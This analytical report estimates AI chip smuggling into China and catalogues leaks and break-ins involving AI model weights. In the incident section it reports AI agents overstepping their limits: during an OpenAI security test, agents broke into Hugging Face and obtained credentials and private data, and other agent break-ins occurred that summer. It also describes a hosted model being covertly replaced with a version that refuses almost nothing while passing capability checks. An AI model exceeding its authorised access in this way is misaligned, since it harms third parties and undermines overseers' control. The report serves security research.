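Earthmade Computer's owner faces charges of export violations, smuggling and money laundering over servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia, Singapore and other places in 2023 and 2024. Diario TI reports that Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies in ten months. The Justice Department did not name the chipmaker, so the $300 million figure may not refer to Nvidia hardware.

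The $160 million figure for Operation Gatekeeper, a Justice Department investigation centred on Texas, includes attempted exports. Hao Global, the main company involved, pleaded guilty, and Epoch AI reports, based on the plea deal, that 1,776 of Nvidia's H100 chips reached China. At $25,000 each, the price implied by other cases on Epoch's list, those chips were worth about $44 million, a little over a quarter of the total.

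The Taiwanese case involves nine people with links to Nvidia, Supermicro, a freight company and other firms. Prosecutors say the group ordered 130 servers and declared Japan as the destination. They say 74 of the servers, or 57%, reached China. Investigators found the operation while looking into drug smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*.

The four cases total between about $0.9 billion and $3 billion, depending almost entirely on whether the Supermicro case is counted as $510 million or $2.5 billion.

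### Megaspeed

The table omits Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, because the only evidence so far is a gap in its inventory. Epoch AI quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but some might have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit.

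Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some inspections, and that the Justice Department is also investigating.

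Tom's Hardware has since relayed a report of a much larger claim, that a former Megaspeed executive helped smuggle $7.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 240,000 chips. That is more than Megaspeed's total recorded imports up to November 2025, so if the claim is right, it must include other companies or later purchases.

### Trade and procurement records

The non-profit C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. If the C4ADS total includes all of that day's trade, the trade makes up about two-thirds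 of it. Some customs entries had suspiciously round values or listed no weight or freight cost. The shipments include AD102 chips, which Nvidia uses in gaming and workstation cards, so not all of the $13.4 million was data-centre hardware.

C4ADS also read Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Those chips would fill seven eight-chip servers. C4ADS could count only chips that a document named, and buyers often placed the chips inside large orders with many products and several vendors.

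Procurement records can overstate or understate diversion. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records for the data company WireScreen. Units and academies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. These records are better evidence of demand than of supply because, as The Wire China points out, they do not show whether controlled chips were ever delivered. The period also starts three years before the chip controls of October 2022, so some of the requests may predate them.

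Customs statistics give a much bigger number. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smugglers have much less reason to mislead Chinese customs than Malaysian customs, because selling the chips is legal in China.

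The gap could also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in the Chinese figures but not in the Malaysian ones. Chinese importers may also have declared a resale price well above the price on the Malaysian side. Even so, $3 billion through one country is hard to reconcile with the idea that smuggling involves a few hundred chips at a time.

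### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and it lets analysts add up different chips. Epoch counts Nvidia's newer B200 as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents. The estimate covers hardware that physically entered China.

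Epoch made two separate estimates of this quantity and averaged them. One starts with chips leaving lawful supply chains, and the other starts with sellers inside China.

On the supply side, Epoch listed twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. It left out attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together about nine-tenths of the total.

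Epoch then used a Monte Carlo simulation to adjust the list for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and for undiscovered smuggling. The simulation repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results.

| Step | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, where Epoch assumes $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion reached China | 141,000 × 0.75 | 106,000 |
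| Megaspeed, where Epoch assumes 0 to 50,000 chips did | 111,000 × 0.5 | 55,000 |
| The other ten cases | taken in full | 30,000 |
| Subtotal | | 191,000 |
| Discount for inaccurate reporting | × 0.8 | 153,000 |
| Allowance for undetected smuggling | ÷ 0.25 | 612,000 |

Epoch's simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this side, somewhat lower than the hand calculation but close to it. Known cases account for about 150,000, and the rest comes from assuming that they are a quarter of the total.

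For its market-side estimate, Epoch followed a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and multiplied the number of vendors in China by the chips each one sells in a year. The evidence on vendors came from news reports. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. In August the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips, and spoke to 11. Epoch's range for 2024 is 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips.

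The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and that the final users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000 smuggled chips for 2024.

Epoch widened the ranges for 2025 because evidence on the number of vendors was thinner. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States stopped unlicensed sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China in those months, about $400 million of it through one reseller. For 2024 and 2025 together, the market-based estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

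### Overlap between the sources

The Financial Times figure of $1 billion and the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment almost certainly include some of the same chips. The servers in the indictment allegedly went to China in April and May 2025, within the period the newspaper covered, and the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro as the maker of popular black-market servers. Adding the two figures would give $1.5 billion, but the true total could be as low as $1 billion. Epoch avoided double counting by averaging its two estimates instead of adding them.

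Double counting within the supply side is a smaller concern. Three brokers on Epoch's list may have bought from larger smugglers who are also on it, but they account for only about 9,000 H100-equivalents. Double counting would matter far more if Megaspeed were the unnamed company in the Supermicro indictment, but Epoch thinks it is not, because Megaspeed reportedly bought from other suppliers.

Epoch's averaging may understate the uncertainty. It averaged random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the supply side because that estimate rests partly on indictments with specific quantities. A high draw from one distribution is often averaged with a middling draw from the other, so the result has a narrower spread than either estimate alone. That is reasonable if the errors are independent, but both estimates rely on much the same journalism, and Epoch does not know which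 method is closer to the truth. Treating the estimates as alternatives, either of which might be right, would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

### Why the interval is so wide

Nearly all of the uncertainty on the supply side comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light. Epoch's median is 25%, and its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%. Putting those two ends into the hand calculation above, and leaving everything else alone, produces 1.5 million and 190,000. Epoch's published interval for the supply side is 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost exactly the same. (A note in the same report gives the range as 10% to 60%, which would raise the lower figure to about 255,000.)

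Epoch chose its 25% detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites rates of 25% and 33%. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because seizing a drug shipment exposes only that shipment, whereas catching a repeat exporter exposes years of invoices. That seems right for a company like Supermicro's alleged customer. It is less convincing for the small sellers described by the Wall Street Journal, many of whom had only dozens of chips a month, and for Chinese firms that set up their own shell companies and never need to advertise.

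Luck has also played a part in detection. Taiwan's investigators were looking for drugs. Bloomberg found a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300, because a Chinese firm had pledged it as collateral for a loan. Bloomberg's story, carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Huang is a former Megaspeed executive), explains that reporters looked up a serial number from the loan filing in a public warranty database, which identified Taiwan's Gigabyte as the manufacturer. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack, and how it reached Shanghai remains unclear.

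Serial numbers could, in principle, be used to measure the share of smuggled chips that prosecutors know about, rather than estimating it by analogy. Suppose reporters collected serial numbers from 1,000 smuggled chips in Chinese data centres and found 250 of them in prosecutors' files. If the sample was representative, prosecutors would know about roughly a quarter of all smuggled chips. Nobody has published such a comparison, and the sample would probably be biased, since firms that pledge smuggled hardware to a bank are presumably less careful than most.

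The other large uncertainty is whether Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Removing Megaspeed from the hand calculation lowers the result from 612,000 to about 435,000, so the supply-side estimate should be nearly 30% lower if the chips never went there. That would still be well above the 153,000 that the known cases support by themselves.

### Other estimates

In June 2025, CNAS published an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). Epoch gives their central estimate as 140,000. As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Several middlemen may advertise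 the same server, and some advertised stock may not exist.

Two senior members of the Biden administration suggested that China had about 25,000 restricted chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation covered by Tom's Hardware. That figure is now hard to defend, because the servers that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks of 2025 would alone hold around 16,000 chips, based on Epoch's conversion of dollars into chips.

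ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents in April 2025, not far from Epoch's 660,000. Both estimates rely on CNAS, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch took its vendor method and some of its ranges from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

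SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, not counting models designed to comply with the rules. It did not publish the number of chips or the mix of generations. Tom's Hardware tried to estimate the number from each chip's power rating, which gives 1.5 million chips if they were all 1,000-watt B200s and 2.1 million if they were all 700-watt H200s. The "up to 1.5 million" in its headline is therefore the low end of that range.

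The same 1.5 gigawatts equals about 2.1 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H200s and 3.75 million if they were B200s. Both are above the top of Epoch's interval. But the 1.5 gigawatts may instead include whole servers, with their processors, memory and fans. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and a B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts. In that case, the estimate falls to between 1.2 million and 2.1 million H100-equivalents.

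The two estimates also end at different dates. Epoch's stops at the end of 2025, and Epoch estimated that 480,000 H100-equivalents entered China that year, three times as many as in 2024. Another ten months at the same pace would bring Epoch's total to about 1.1 million, close to the lowest reading of SemiAnalysis's figure. The pace may have changed, since police disrupted several large operations in 2026 while rising prices made smuggling more profitable. The estimates are closer than the headlines suggest, but SemiAnalysis has disclosed too little for outsiders to check its number.

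### Diversion as a share of chips sold

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post that uses Epoch's data, puts worldwide sales of advanced AI chips since 2022 at 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate of diverted chips is 3.3% of that total, with an interval of 1.5% to 8%. The total includes chips from makers other than Nvidia, so the diverted share of Nvidia's output would be higher.

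In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* (2025). But in December 2026 he told the Senate committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Nvidia has responded to the large estimates by saying that diversion amounts to less than half of one percent. The accuracy of that figure depends on which chips Nvidia counts as diverted and what total it divides them by.

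0.5% of 20 million H100-equivalents is 100,000. The table uses Epoch's prices to convert the four prosecutions to H100-equivalents and compares them with the other totals.

| What counts as diverted | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global's plea deal only | 1,776 | 0.01% |
| Four prosecutions, with Supermicro at $510 million | 49,000 | 0.2% |
| Four prosecutions, with Supermicro at $1.25 billion | 90,000 | 0.45% |
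| Four prosecutions, with Supermicro at $2.5 billion | 161,000 | 0.8% |
| Every allegation on Epoch's list | 282,000 | 1.4% |
| Epoch's median estimate | 660,000 | 3.3% |

Nvidia's figure is defensible as an estimate of the diversion prosecutors have traced so far, but much harder to defend as an estimate of all diversion. On the narrowest reading of the court cases, the true total could be below 100,000 only if prosecutors had already caught about half of all smuggling. If most of the $2.5 billion went to China, they would have had to catch at least 90%. Court cases cannot show what share was caught, because they contain no information about smugglers who were never caught.

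Comparing past diversions with current sales can also make diversion look rarer than it is. The narrowest total for the four cases is slightly less than $1 billion, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's nearly $200 billion in data-centre sales in the two quarters to late October 2026. But most of those diversions happened in 2024 and 2025, when sales were far smaller. As sales grow, the percentage falls each quarter even if diversion has not slowed.

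Nvidia's explanation of smuggling also weakens its estimate. Huang told senators that the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer" and a supply chain too complicated to track. If Nvidia cannot track its chips that far, it has little basis for a firm upper limit on how many are diverted.

Even if Nvidia is right, diversion is far more common than freight theft. Thieves take roughly 0.05% of the value shipped, so a diversion rate of 0.5% would be ten times the theft rate, and Epoch's median estimate would be more than sixty times the theft rate.

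The 3% figure is an average, so the risk of an individual sale may be much higher or lower. Two buyers account for nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch's list. A seller deciding whether to fill an order needs to know how likely that customer is to be a front. The chance is presumably tiny for a large American cloud company and much higher for a new reseller in Southeast Asia. Calculating it would require the number of customers of each type, which none of the estimates includes.

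### How rule changes alter the count

A chip counts as diverted only if shipping it broke the rules, so a rule change can alter the number of diverted chips even if smugglers' behaviour stays the same. For example, China legally imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips before April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence. In May, the same shipments without a licence would have been smuggling. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports itself, so an importer could break Chinese rules while obeying American ones.

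In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased controls on selling the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X to China. The agency now reviews applications to sell these chips case by case. Conditions published in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and require buyers to screen their own customers.

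An H200 seen in a Chinese data centre in 2025 was strong evidence of diversion, but one seen in late 2026 may have arrived under licence. This weakens methods that rely on what is on sale in China, such as CNAS's search of online listings. China has discouraged purchases of American chips but made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so some companies could have many licensed H200s and others none. Blackwell chips in China are still a reliable sign of diversion, because the United States has never allowed their sale there without a licence and President Trump has said he does not want them to go there for now.

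In November 2026, the United States introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. Before it took effect, a Malaysian company that bought servers and kept them broke no American rule. Exporters now need a licence to send those servers to Malaysia unless the user has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

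Selling servers to Malaysia without a licence is now an offence even if they stay there. Such a sale is diversion under the usual definition, but counting it doesn't help an analyst measure how much hardware reaches China. Many cases from 2027 onwards are likely to be of this type. The simplest solution is to record the rule broken and the chips' final location separately, and to compare years only by the number of chips that reached China.

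The rule may also push smugglers towards other countries, so a fall in suspicious trade through Malaysia would not be enough to show that smuggling had declined. The Commerce Department said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Chips rented abroad

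Epoch left rented computing power out of its estimate because Chinese companies could generally rent it legally before November 2026. Rentals of about 750 H100s or more now require a licence, and The Vanguard USA reports that operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain one.

It should still be excluded because the hardware does not move. The owner can cut off the customer, and the United States can order the owner to do so. Neither measure works on a smuggled server.

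Whether rentals are counted matters because renting may be the larger channel. The blog post on cloud rentals estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents abroad. The low end is close to Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, so adding rentals would at least double the total. The range is wide because cloud providers do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers.

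Renting computing power and smuggling chips are also substitutes. A Chinese developer that loses access to a rented cluster in Malaysia under the November rule could replace it by buying servers on the grey market. If the rule works as intended, demand for smuggled chips could rise in 2027, and an estimate of smuggling based on 2024 and 2025 would then be too low.

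## Known losses of model weights

Three sets of privately held model weights are publicly known to have leaked: NovelAI's image model in 2022, Meta's first LLaMA in 2023 and an old Mistral model in 2024. None was a leading closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells only access. As of 5 December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of such a model's weights. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from autumn 2026, Alper likewise found few known cases of weight theft by malicious actors.

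Because there are so few known losses, estimates of how likely theft is depend heavily on how each case is classified. An estimator needs to know whether the weights left the owner's control, whether they belonged to the developer's most capable model, and whether the person responsible broke in, misused their access, or shared a copy they had received in confidence.

### Leaks of weights

In October 2022 Anlatan, owner of the subscription story and anime-image generator NovelAI, announced that intruders had got into its code repositories. Copies of its image model were soon circulating online. A user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces a takedown notice that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November over "leaked checkpoint" files (saved copies of a model's weights). The post also accuses a free image model, anything-v3.0, of infringing NovelAI's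 copyright. The accusation is unproven, but anyone can blend leaked weights into another model, which is one reason they are hard to recall.

The NovelAI case is the only one of the three that began with a break-in. It is also the least like a theft from a leading laboratory, because its developer, Anlatan, was a small company that had adapted the model from Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public.

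Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It approved researchers case by case before they could download the weights, CyberScoop reported. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders also pass the file on to others. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

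Meta did not deny the leak and said its goal was to share "state-of-the-art" models with researchers, Boughedda reported. In June 2023, US Senator Hawley and a colleague wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of such a release (Hawley, 2023). The letter compared LLaMA's text with that of products from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. LLaMA was probably Meta's best language model at the time, which makes this the most serious of the three leaks in terms of capability.

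Leaking Meta's weights did not require hacking the company, because many people already had a copy. If a developer gives its weights to 1,000 researchers and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Meta has not published the true numbers, but this example shows why carefully vetting individuals does little once the list is long.

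The Mistral leak happened the same way, though fewer recipients had the model. In January 2024 a strong language model called "Miqu" appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported speculation that Mistral, a French developer, had leaked it deliberately, since the company often released models without fanfare. TechBriefly (2024) reproduced a 31 January post in which Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few selected customers.

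Mensch called Miqu an old model, so it was not Mistral's best, but it may have been close. The Decoder reported that in informal user tests, run within days of the leak, Miqu matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model on most measures and sometimes beat Mistral Medium, the company's strongest commercial model. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better.

The leaked copy was also quantised, meaning each number was stored with less precision to make the file smaller. Miqu's 70 billion weights would fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, but only 35 at half a byte. RAND counted the large size of frontier weights as an advantage for defenders, and quantisation removes some of that advantage with a modest loss of quality.

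Two of the three leaks, LLaMA and Miqu, came from people whom the developer had trusted with a copy. The leading closed developers do not give weights to researchers or customers, so these two leaks are poor evidence of the risk at OpenAI or Anthropic. They are much more relevant to a company that installs its model on customers' own machines.

All three leaks happened within 16 months, and no others have become public in the 34 months since. Better security may be part of the reason. Another is that Meta made Llama 2 free to download in July 2023, and other developers have since published strong models too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download, were already in wide use across the American economy because they are cheap and perform close to the frontier. People who would once have posted a leaked model for the thrill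 of it, or to give hobbyists something to run, now have less reason to. But free models do little to discourage a state or a rival company that wants the best model available.

### Break-ins and near misses

Several other incidents are often mentioned alongside these leaks although no weights are known to have left.

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of how the company designs its AI, according to a New York Times report cited in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The stolen details came from a forum where employees discussed upcoming technologies, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The theft is still relevant to weight security because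 a thief needs to know a model's architecture to run its weights.

Suno, which makes a music generator, lost source code in a breach it discovered in November 2025. The company told reporters the code was mostly outdated and no longer in use, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. The hacker also claimed to have customer records, including payment records, which Suno disputes. Neither Suno nor the hacker listed model weights among the stolen files.

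A packaging error at Anthropic in March 2026 also exposed code, about 500,000 lines of the source for its programming assistant, Claude Code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Claude Code is the software around the model, so anyone who copied it still had to pay Anthropic for access to Claude itself.

The entry, which has a machine-written summary, comes from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Its title could mislead anyone compiling a count, because the "model theft" refers to Anthropic's allegation that Chinese firms used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. This is distillation, which does not involve copying weights. A search of the database for "theft" would therefore return one entry that covers two incidents, neither of them a theft of weights.

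The most alarming near miss involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. In April 2026, members of a private online group began using it without permission. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Group members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg reported that they still had access.

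Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that the access extended beyond one vendor's environment, according to The Next Web. The group could use the model but had no copy of its weights. Even so, an outsider who can reach a model through a contractor has already passed some of the defences that protect its weights.

International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, and also reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has described the agents obtaining credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but not model weights.

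In November, an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model hosted by the infrastructure company Prime Intellect with a version that refused almost no harmful requests, according to *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The weights were public, so nothing confidential was lost. But an intruder who can replace the weights on a company's servers can probably also read them, and this one might have copied the model if it had been private.

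| Incident | Weights left the owner's control? | Developer's most capable model? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | yes | probably, but far from the leading models | break-in |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | no, design details only | not applicable | break-in |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | yes | probably | copy given in confidence |
| Miqu, January 2024 | yes, in compressed form | no | copy given in confidence |
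| Suno, November 2025 | none reported, source code | not applicable | break-in |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | no, source code | not applicable | developer's own error |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | no, use only | yes, or close to it | misuse of a contractor's access |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | none reported, credentials and some private data | not applicable | break-in by AI agents |
| Prime Intellect, November 2026 | no, replaced | not applicable, public weights | break-in |

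Criminal and civil cases against employees accused of taking trade secrets are not in the table.

### How the definition changes the count

Depending on the definition, the same record contains anywhere from no incidents to nine.

| What counts | Incidents added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights | none | 0 |
| Any private weights taken in a break-in | NovelAI | 1 |
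| Any private weights spread without the owner's consent | LLaMA, Miqu | 3 |
| Break-ins at AI developers that took code or design details | OpenAI, Suno | 5 |
| Unauthorised use of a private model, or accidental release of code | Mythos Preview, Claude Code | 7 |
| Break-ins at companies that host models for others | Hugging Face, Prime Intellect | 9 |

RAND's count of one case, arguably two, falls between the counts in the first and third rows. It covers leaks by any route and presumably refers to LLaMA and Miqu. The first row is zero only if LLaMA is not counted as a closed model, on the grounds that Meta had already given copies away. That exclusion is right for an estimate about OpenAI or Anthropic today, but RAND's figure is the better measure of how often a prominent developer has lost control of its weights.

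The count of three is fairly reliable, because a leaked language model attracts thousands of users within days and anyone can examine its files. The count of nine could easily be higher. It omits the theft from Mercor, for example, and small breaches at AI companies may get no press. A longer search would probably add several cases to the bottom rows and none to the top ones.

The nine incidents are mainly useful to an estimate as evidence about defences, since not all of them were attempts to steal weights. The OpenAI and Suno hackers may have wanted whatever they could get, the Claude Code release involved no thief, and the Mythos group apparently wanted to try the model. Outsiders have repeatedly got further into AI companies, including leading developers, than those companies intended, at least once through a contractor.

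### Why silence is weak evidence

The zero in the first row could mean that nobody has stolen a leading closed model, or that somebody has and the public does not know. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the theft is harder to notice than the theft of a server.

All three known leaks came to light because somebody posted the weights online for others to use. A rival company or an intelligence service would want to keep the model to itself and hide the theft so that the owner didn't change its defences. The public record therefore covers only thieves who share what they take. Thirty-four months without a leak on 4chan is reasonable evidence that few such people have obtained frontier weights lately, but almost no evidence about whether spies have.

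A stolen copy of a model could be in heavy use without outsiders noticing. The holder can run it on private machines without sending any requests to the developer. The holder could also train a new model on the stolen model's answers and publish the new one, which would look like the product of ordinary distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee alleges that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If some of that extraction had used stolen weights instead of customer accounts, the published Chinese models might look much the same.

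Developers can check their logs for signs that a model was distilled rather than built from stolen weights. Distillation through accounts leaves a record of the questions asked, so a model that closely imitates Claude would be suspicious if Anthropic's logs had no matching traffic. Outsiders cannot run this check because they don't have the logs.

It is uncertain how well developers would detect the copying itself, and the incidents of 2026 give reason for doubt. The Mythos group used one of the world's most closely held models for up to three weeks, and Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that it learned of this from someone else. The substitute model at Prime Intellect stayed in place for 53 hours, even though customers were using it and its behaviour had changed. It scored the same as the original on capability tests, so the usual checks would have missed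 it. If an intruder had only copied the file, there would have been no change in the model for anyone to notice.

An experiment by the security researcher HD Moore offers some evidence of compromise at companies that host AI models. He sent nearly two million requests to AI services, each containing a unique fake credential, and watched for attempts to use the credentials. Attackers tried hundreds of them, some within hours, which Moore took as a sign that at least three hosting providers had been compromised, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. The experiment detected theft of customers' data, not of weights, and only because the thieves used what they had taken. The watermark in Miqu should have served a similar purpose for Mistral, but a watermark helps only if someone can inspect the copy.

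The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already acknowledged, in an August risk report, gaps in its defences against state hackers and sophisticated insiders. A developer that cannot reliably keep such attackers out may also fail to detect them.

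Even a theft that the developer discovers may stay private. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion in April of that year, but Fortune (2024) reported that it had not told the public. It did not notify the FBI either, according to Digital Trends. Executives reasoned that no customer or partner information was stolen and that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. Nialler9 reported that Suno did not notify its users of its breach and confirmed it only when journalists had the story. Developers that lose weights would have stronger motives for silence. An announcement could not recover the weights, and it would alarm customers and investors and encourage other thieves.

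There is also a decent argument that the theft of a company's best model would become public. Dozens of people inside the company would know about it, and some would talk. The OpenAI intrusion was far less serious and still reached the New York Times within about 15 months. AI companies have also been surprisingly willing to publish embarrassing incidents. In August 2026 The Next Web pointed out that the companies involved had themselves disclosed all of that summer's break-ins by AI agents, and that regulators had caught none. But we cannot tell from disclosed incidents how many others stayed secret. The companies in those cases may also have had little choice, since their agents had broken into other firms that could have disclosed the break-ins first.

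I therefore find undiscovered theft a better explanation than concealment for any thefts that are missing from the record.

 

Governments also have reasons to keep thefts secret. A state that steals weights will not announce it, and the victim's government may not want to reveal what it knows or how it found out. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee's report has a classified annex. The annex does not necessarily describe a theft, but officials clearly know more about attacks on American developers than public sources report.

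A short calculation shows how much the silence should change an estimate. Let p be the probability, before looking at the public record, that somebody has stolen a leading closed model's weights since 2023. Let d be the probability that such a theft would have become public by now. The probability that a theft happened, given that none is public, is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Let p be the estimated chance that a theft has happened, before considering that none has been reported, and d the chance that a theft would become public. If p is 20% and d is 25%, the absence of a public report lowers the estimate only to about 16%. If d is 90%, the estimate falls to about 2%. The 25% is the detection rate that Epoch AI assumed for smuggled chips, used here for lack of a measured one. The value of d is the chance that the developer notices a theft multiplied by the chance that the news then gets out. If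 developers notice 30% of thefts and 80% of those become public, d is 24%. Even if every noticed theft became public, d would rise only to 30%, so better detection would make the public record far more informative than more disclosure would.

### What developers have to report

Members of Congress have asked developers about model theft, but the developers faced no penalty for ignoring these requests. On 30 April 2026 Senator Banks's office (2026) published letters asking nine companies whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies to notify the government of security threats. Alper reported that at the end of September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked five developers for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights.

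California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or exfiltration, only if death or bodily injury results, so a theft that injured no one would not have to be reported under that clause.

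None of the nine incidents above appears to meet it. NovelAI's model, LLaMA and Miqu were also trained with far fewer computing operations than the law's threshold of 10^26. Reports under the act are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

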